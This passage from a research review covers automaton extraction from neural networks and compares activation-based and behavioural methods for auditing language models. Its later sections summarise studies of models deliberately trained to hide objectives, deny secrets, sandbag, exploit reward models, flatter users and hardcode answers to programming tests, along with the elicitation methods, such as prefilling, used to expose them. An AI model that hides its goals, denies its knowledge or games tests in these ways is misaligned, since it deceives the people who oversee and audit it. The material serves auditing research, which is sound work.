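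The last layer is a safer place to look, because the network must compute its output from the activations there. But those activations may leave out information that affects later outputs. For example, a parity network might have the same last-layer vector after 50 ones as after 90, and correctly output Even both times, but handle the next 1 correctly only after the 50.

### Extraction with and without activations

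*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) applies the method of Weiss and colleagues to small one-layer transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton that gives each state an output from a fixed list, which can contain outputs other than accept and reject. The method uses the transformer's outputs to answer membership queries and a partition of its last-layer activations to help find counterexamples.

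The transformers were trained on strings of 32 symbols from seven regular languages, with three runs per language. Extraction recovered the target machine in every run for five languages, and in two of the three runs for each of the other two, one of which was parity. However, the parity transformers were right only 46% of the time at the end of strings of 100 symbols, and the extracted machines agreed with them only 50% of the time. As in Muškardin's experiments on recurrent networks, an extracted automaton can be correct for the language but describe the network badly.

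The activations may not have helped much here. Adriaensen and Maene trained these transformers to output the name of the automaton's current state, so each output is already the answer to a label query. A breadth-first search using only outputs would have recovered the two-state parity machine in five queries.

In a further experiment, the training data contained only strings in the language, so the transformers had no examples of what follows an illegal symbol and didn't learn the dead state. For the language of strings made up only of 1s, they scored 0% at the end of the test strings. The extracted machines also lacked the dead state, and agreed with the transformers on every test string. Extraction exposed a flaw that a common accuracy measure can miss, because that measure ignores everything after the first illegal symbol. But querying the transformers on almost any string containing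 a 0 would also have exposed it.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then used the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract a DFA from the recurrent network. They describe the transformer as a black box, but they trained the recurrent network to match the transformer's final activations as well as its accept-or-reject answers. They also tried training it on the answers alone. The table gives the share of strings on which the extracted DFA agreed with the transformer.

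| Language | Transformer's own accuracy | Agreement with activations | Agreement without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| Tomita 6 | 50% | 76% | 51% |
| brackets, up to two levels deep | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| brackets, up to four levels deep | 96% | 95% | 90% |

This comparison is closer to a fair test of whether activations help than most of the experiments on recurrent networks, because the two versions differ only in whether the imitator matches the activations. Agreement was higher with matching in all four languages, and the gain was largest on a language the transformer had not learned. An accurate automaton would be most informative in that case, because nobody knows in advance what it should look like.

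However, the version without activations learned from a fixed set of roughly a thousand strings, each labeled with one bit. It received no output probabilities, and L* queried the imitator although it could have queried the transformer. The results therefore show that activations help an imitator with little data, but they don't show whether activations help an extractor that can query the transformer. It is also puzzling that, for parity, the imitator agreed with the transformer on only half the strings, yet the DFA extracted from that imitator agreed with the transformer on 99.6%.

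### How trained transformers track state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for shortcuts inside trained networks. They trained language models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Tasks of this kind with five objects can simulate any finite automaton, so they are a demanding test of state tracking.

They mainly used a form of activation patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changes the final order. While running the network on the changed sequence, they restored the original activations for the first $t$ positions at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If a network worked through the sequence step by step, one position per layer, the number of positions they had to restore would grow by one with each layer. In the trained networks, that number grew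 exponentially, as expected if each layer combines stretches twice as long as the layer before.

The networks fell into two types. One used this method throughout. The other first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar method for the rest. Sometimes two networks differed in type only because they were trained on the same data in a different order. The first type generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

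The two types can also be told apart by their outputs. In the second type, the even-or-odd part of the answer stays correct on longer sequences than the full answer, whereas in the first type both fail at the same length. Li and colleagues used this difference to classify networks in their later experiments. The patching results were still useful, because they showed how the networks combine rearrangements and gave a reason to score the even-or-odd part separately.

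Architecture can matter more than the extraction method. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained models on records of code that rearranges five objects and only occasionally prints their order. A transformer with 280 million parameters did not learn to track the order, while a linear recurrent network of the same size learned it perfectly and remained accurate on longer records. Rescaling the recurrent network's third head damaged its tracking, but rescaling any other head had no effect. An automaton would be much easier to extract from such a network than from one that spreads the computation over many layers and positions.

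Pretrained language models also seem not to keep a running state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts in which objects go into and out of seven boxes, followed by a question about one box. Linear probes at the last word before the answer predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes for the locations of all the mentioned objects stayed below 30%. The models apparently gathered information about a box only once the question named it, and in one step, without working through the changes in order.

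Tang and colleagues also found that, when told to remove an object, the model marks the object as removed regardless of which box it is in. The existing benchmark could not reveal this because no two boxes held objects with the same name. Three kinds of failure follow from this finding, and the table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
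|---|---|---|
| the text removes the object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| two boxes hold an object with the same name, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| the text removes the object and later puts it in a box again | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the activations of the smaller model brought the object back in 66%, 73% and 24% of these failures respectively.

This is one of the better examples of activations revealing something that existing behavioural tests had missed. A language model accepts a vast number of short texts, and the activations helped identify which ones to try. Anyone could have found the failures without the activations by trying the right short sentences.

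### When the state is a probability

All these tasks have a definite current state. Much of the recent work on states in transformers uses hidden Markov models, where the symbols seen so far may leave the state uncertain. The best possible predictor then keeps a belief, a probability for each hidden state. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and A emits the symbol 0 with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. After a 0, the probability that the process was in A rises to

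$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

The general rule also allows for the move to a new state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

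Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. One of their processes has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state. The possible beliefs form a fractal. After training a transformer to predict the next symbol, they used linear regression to map its 64 activations to the correct beliefs, and the regression's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief was paired with which input.

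A process with three hidden states may therefore have infinitely many belief states, and a finite automaton cannot represent them all separately. An extractor can group nearby belief states, but the extraction method determines the number of groups, and the groups need not correspond to anything discrete in the network.

Another of their processes shows what activations can reveal beyond the next prediction. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once the position in the cycle is clear, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit is needed to predict the third. There are 36 possible beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the beliefs they read from the activations closely followed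 distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed differences in the next-bit probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$).

The whole pattern appeared only in the combined activations from all layers, so an extractor that read only the last layer would have missed much of it.

A single query of the output probabilities would not have separated these beliefs, but a learner could separate them by adding one more bit to each of two prefixes and reading the next probabilities, which show the effect of the first random bit. The algorithms of Golowich and colleagues and of Liu and Moitra rely on comparing continuations in this way. With activations, one run is enough to distinguish the beliefs, but only for someone who has the map from activations to beliefs, and Shai and colleagues needed the correct beliefs to fit that map.

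*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that similar patterns occur in recurrent networks as well as transformers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers trained on the joint behaviour of two interacting agents and found separate beliefs about each agent. If each agent has ten hidden states, a joint belief needs 100 probabilities, while two separate beliefs need only 20 in total. An extractor that finds the two parts can describe them separately, as it could with a network that runs several small automata side by side.

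### Markovian Circuit Tracing

A regression can recover beliefs from activations even if training did not put them there, because the activations also contain the recent symbols, and a belief may be easy to compute from those. Abdullah X (2026) tested for this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using controls that most earlier studies lacked.

The data came from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The rule for moving between states was always the same, but the symbols revealed the state to different degrees. The first state emitted its most common symbol 78% of the time with easy observability, 45% with medium and 24% with hard. Each level had five training runs, for 15 in all. Every two-layer transformer came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor, so all had learned the task well.

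The procedure for recovering the transition rule was as follows:

1. Record the activations on one set of sequences and divide them into four clusters with k-means.
2. Match each cluster to a hidden state, using the true states as a guide.
3. Keep the clusters fixed, run the network on new sequences, and count how often it moves from each cluster to each other one.
4. Compare these frequencies with the true transition probabilities.

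The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the four states. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The table also gives the error for an untrained but otherwise identical transformer, and for the trained network's cluster sequence after shuffling.

| Observability | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
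| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy case, a network with random weights did almost as well as the trained one, whose error was less than a third of the shuffled baseline's. Without the untrained network for comparison, the result would have looked like a clear success. The untrained network probably did well because the latest symbol nearly determines the state, and even random weights turn different symbols into different vectors. If so, the clusters mostly reflect the input.

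Training made a clear difference only with medium observability, where it lowered the error in all five runs, by 0.049 on average. With hard observability, the trained network did no better than the controls, although it predicted the symbols almost perfectly. Results declined in the same way from easy to hard observability under a second transition rule. A sparse autoencoder, which represents activations with a small number of active features, did not improve the results.

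The beliefs themselves gave even less evidence of learning. A linear probe recovered them about equally well from trained and untrained networks. A probe given only the last four symbols did slightly better than one given the trained network's activations with easy observability, and much better with medium observability (an error of 0.011 against 0.025). Clustering the last four symbols directly gave very poor transition rules, with errors around 1, but this is a weak baseline. Since the four symbols predict the beliefs so well, clustering the predicted beliefs would probably have worked much better.

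Abdullah X also tested whether the clusters affect what the network predicts. The swap test replaces an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. If a cluster works like a state, a swap within it should change the prediction very little. The state-forcing test replaces the activation at position 12 with the centre of a chosen cluster, and the prediction should then match the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state. The table gives the change in the prediction for the swaps and the remaining distance from the target probabilities for state forcing.

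| Observability | Swap, same cluster | Swap, different cluster | No forcing | Correct centre | Wrong centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The choice of cluster clearly matters with easy and medium observability, but with hard observability the correct and wrong centres work equally well, so the clusters no longer act as separate states.

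These tests show less than they seem to. If the layers are numbered in the usual way, the activations come from the end of the second and last layer, where only the final conversion into probabilities remains. Replacing the whole vector there gives the donor's own prediction, so one could get the swap results just by comparing the network's predictions on the two original sequences. There are also no results for the untrained network on either test, so the strongest evidence that training created useful states is still the lower transition error with medium observability.

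Even that improvement might have been possible using outputs alone. The best prediction is an average of the four states' symbol probabilities, weighted by the belief. In all three settings, different beliefs give different predictions, so someone who knew the symbol probabilities could calculate the belief from an accurate network's output. The study did not include a comparison with clusters of output probabilities, which would have shown whether the activations add anything.

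### Information that a model contains but does not use

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked which method language models use to predict sequences from hidden Markov models they first see in the prompt. They compared the predictions of 12 language models with those of known algorithms. No single algorithm matched the models in every setting, so several candidates remained.

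They then examined the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. In a setting where the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, a linear probe could easily recover the prediction one would make from the latest symbol alone. But when they patched the activations to change that prediction, the model's output hardly changed. Patches based on the last four symbols had a much stronger effect. So the model seems to rely on several recent symbols, and the probe alone would have been misleading.

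The opposite check, on OLMo-2-1B, was a similar reason for caution. The correct beliefs were easy to read from the model's activations, but even replacing the whole activation vector at a position did not move the output towards the prediction implied by the new belief. This is probably partly because the model predicts such sequences poorly anyway.

Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states. The transformer's attention concentrated on a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. A table of recent symbols and their weights would describe this network better than an automaton whose states represent the three hidden states. A finite window of symbols is also a finite automaton, but with three possible symbols and a window of eight, it can have $3^8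 = 6{,}561$ states.

Beliefs are even harder to find in a model trained on ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can also appear without any mixture of beliefs, when each feature covers a different range of contexts. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

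## Comparisons of internal and behavioural methods on language models

Nobody knows the correct automaton for a language model trained on ordinary text, and there may be no small one. To test ways of investigating such models, researchers plant something in one, such as a rule, a secret or an objective, and ask a person or another language model that hasn't been told what it is to find it. Finding one planted behaviour is much easier than extracting a whole automaton, but it lets researchers compare investigators who can use the activations with those who can't.

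### The dispute over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, because access to its weights and activations lets them search for failures more effectively, interpret the model and fine-tune it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued more cautiously that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any architecture, and its results are direct observations of the system's behaviour. The question of when an audit needs more access remained open.

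The objection to internal methods is that they have yet to beat strong behavioural ones. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that an internal tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right questions. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) adds that anyone who can read a model's activations can also prompt it. A fair test therefore measures how much access to activations improves on good prompting alone.

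### Hidden objectives and secrets

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, and sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that worked. The fourth team could only query the model. This favours fuller access, but four teams are a small sample, and the training data may have mattered as much as the activations.

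Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, separated the two kinds of access more carefully. They trained models to use one of three secrets while denying any knowledge of it:

- a word, which the model gives hints about (Gemma 2 9B)
- an instruction that appears in the prompt in encoded form (Llama 3.3 70B)
- the user's gender (Gemma 2 9B)

The investigator was a smaller language model that saw one exchange and the output of one tool. When the exchange was an ordinary conversation, internal tools improved its guesses in most settings. One of them was the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer directly into predictions of the next word. The same tools gave little or no help when applied to the model before it learned the secret, so the improvement came from the planted knowledge.

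When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the best method was prefilling, a behavioural method in which the experimenter writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal tools helped less, because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its activations may then not contain it. Almost no method worked on direct questions about the secret word. Internal tools had done very well on this word in an earlier version of the experiment, but only because the model had been trained on little else and its activations were biased towards the word.

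In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a UK AI Security Institute exercise on models that hide their abilities. They report that probes, an internal method, did better than behavioural tests but also flagged harmless models, and neither approach was reliable. The investigators classified only one of five models correctly, or two of five once they could also train the models.

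### Fourteen behaviours and one investigator

AuditBench allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

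The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The table shows how often one of its guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
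| writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| any of these three, without generated prompts | about 35% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last tool uses the model's internals. It tries to make the model more honest by adding a vector to its activations, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

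The other internal tools did better than steering towards honesty, but none matched the best behavioural tools. On models trained with documents and the weaker method against admissions, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger method against admissions, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

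The gap between 35% and 58% matters as much to the dispute as the ranking. Both versions of text completion give the same access, but in the better one a second language model writes varied prompts and runs them all. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs. A comparison with the weaker version would have made several internal tools look competitive.

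The comparison doesn't control for the number of queries, though. The investigator could write 25,000 tokens, but tool outputs didn't count towards this limit, so the generated prompts were extra queries. Three of the internal tools used activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts.

Internals clearly helped in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this scepticism in one of 16 runs on an easier version of the model. Sparse autoencoders raised the number to eight, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Prefilling and text completion with generated prompts each reached 15.

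Useful evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. For a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, sparse autoencoders found features related to the format of programming problems. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

### A planted rule and ten examples

Pando is closest to automaton extraction because the behaviour planted in each model follows an exact rule. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to random decision trees. A model might be given ten fields describing a car, such as its colour and year, and decide whether to buy it using a tree that tests only one to four of them. The investigator received ten random inputs with the model's answers, sometimes along with the output of a tool that examines the model's internals on those inputs, and had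 to predict the model's answers to other inputs.

Most internal tools, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, were no better than the ten examples alone. The exceptions were gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly each field affects the output. The table compares the best of these, relevance patching, with the examples alone, on models that were not trained to explain their answers. The score for fields is 100% if the investigator names exactly the fields the tree tests.

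| Depth of tree | Accuracy, examples alone | Accuracy, with relevance patching | Fields, examples alone | Fields, with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their answers truthfully and others to explain them falsely. When the explanations were true, asking for them gave 81.8% accuracy, slightly more than relevance patching (79.4%). Accuracy from asking dropped to 73.1% when the explanations were false, below the 78.7% from relevance patching.

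They also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

$$\text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the answer. If it adds 0.02 nats, for example, accuracy can rise by at most ten percentage points. If the examples covered every possible input, the tool would add no information. The bound does not account for the amount of computation required, which is the subject of the classical hardness proofs, so an internal tool could still save a lot of computation even when it adds no information.

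The advantage of gradients may therefore come mostly from the small number of examples. Someone without the weights could estimate a field's effect by changing that field and running the model again, which takes about ten more queries per example. Pando didn't allow this because the inputs were random and their number was fixed.

Better use of the examples also narrowed the gap. One program had no internal access but was given the information that the rule was a decision tree. It took a vote among trees that fit the ten examples. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models without explanations, compared with 75.0% for the language-model investigator with the same examples and 79.7% with relevance patching. For models with false explanations, its accuracy was 78.5%, almost the same as with relevance patching.

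To find out why the other internal tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the score that each tool gave to each field. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mainly on which field it was. The logit lens mostly showed what was in the model's input rather than how the model used it.

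### How the behaviour was planted

The way researchers plant a behaviour in a model can decide the result of a comparison. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits in small language models, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each habit about equally often. They also trained other models to imitate the outputs of the first set. An investigator using activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators. The ranking of the training methods changed from one habit to another, so a result for one planted model may not hold for another with the same behaviour.

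Bad training can also make behavioural methods less effective. Wang and colleagues found that the published Pando models had lost some of their ability to chat, and that one model trained to answer only yes or no gave no reasons even when asked. They retrained 80 of the models with a method that did less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the damage may have made internal tools less effective too.

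Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B and had a language model investigate 163 of the resulting models. The investigator could prompt each model and read its reasoning, and each use of an internal tool used two of its 15 turns. All three internal tools helped it find a bias about race, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. Prompting alone worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their reasoning. Whether the internal tools helped therefore depended on the bias and on how openly the model revealed it.

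### Behaviour that nobody planted

Narrow training can leave traces of a planted behaviour in the activations even on unrelated prompts, which makes the behaviour easier to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying unexpected behaviours that models already had. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

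Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on predicting the effect of such changes without running them. It received the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two models, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

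The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder described this connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In terms of automata, the predictor had a description of the current state but needed information about a transition. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow activation patching, because it would have come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations with these tools, but it leaves open what setting activations could add.

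Behavioural methods also describe differences between two models well. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method based on language-model descriptions performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. But internal tools are still changing quickly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved these autoencoders' results on several auditing tasks by combining activations from several layers and positions and by reducing false claims, although long training made some results worse.

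### Whether mechanistic methods are necessary

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey mechanistic interpretability and count the early work on extracting automata from recurrent networks as part of its history. They note that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They consider behavioural tests essential because they are fast and cheap, but think mechanistic analysis is most needed for four purposes:

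- finding intentions that a model's outputs hide
- explaining how a model produces a behaviour
- verifying that a model lacks some capability
- giving safety guarantees for inputs that nobody has tested

Advocates of internal methods argue mainly that two models can behave identically in every test and still work differently, with one relying on a shortcut that fails outside those tests. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

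This argument is convincing for the second purpose, since behaviour alone can't determine which of several possible mechanisms a model uses. For the last two, needing internal methods doesn't show that those methods can achieve them. Behavioural tests can reveal a capability but can't prove its absence, yet even with all the weights, proving that a network accepts no string of a given length is as hard as satisfiability. An incomplete mechanistic explanation can't establish absence either, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are often incomplete and may identify only one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour.

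### What the tests say about the proofs

None of these tests comes close to the cases in the hardness proofs. A preference for Italian dishes is easy to discover once someone thinks to ask about food, and a decision tree over ten fields is easy to learn with well-chosen queries. Investigators also have a good idea of what a planted behaviour might be, whereas they have nothing to help them guess a random password. The success of behavioural methods here therefore doesn't contradict the proofs. The failure of a particular internal tool also doesn't show that the activations lack the information. The tests can still show whether access to internals helps more with rare triggers, composed rules and limited queries, where the theory predicts an advantage.

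The evidence on rare triggers is mixed. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. If no prompt activates the behaviour, reading the activations may reveal as little as a label query that never reaches the relevant state. The tool that succeeded was behavioural and made the model write the user's messages. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

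By contrast, Szablewski and colleagues' results favour internal methods. Activation oracles often identified a model's habit from its activations on unrelated prompts, while an investigator who saw only the answers to unrelated prompts almost never did. But the investigator couldn't choose its own prompts, and the oracles compared the activations with those of a model without the habit, which an auditor may not have access to. The oracles also succeeded much less often on imitators, which suggests that they were partly detecting traces of the training method.

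Pando partly supports the prediction for composed rules. Relevance patching improved the score for naming the right fields by 6 points at depth 1 and by 23 points at depths 3 and 4. Accuracy improved most at depths 2 and 3, by about 6.5 points, but by only 3.6 points at depth 4. A tree of depth 4 has 16 paths, so ten examples can't cover them all, and knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the answer at the end of each path. No one seems to have run a test with a planted rule like an intersection of many automata, where the proofs predict a much larger advantage.

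The prediction about limited queries has the clearest support. In Pando, when only three examples were available instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about ten points for models with no explanation or a false one. This advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. Auditors can usually run far more than ten queries. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues included 5 to 15 experiments, with 30 responses per experiment, and cost about one to two dollars. A limit of ten queries is more realistic when each query is a task that takes hours to run.
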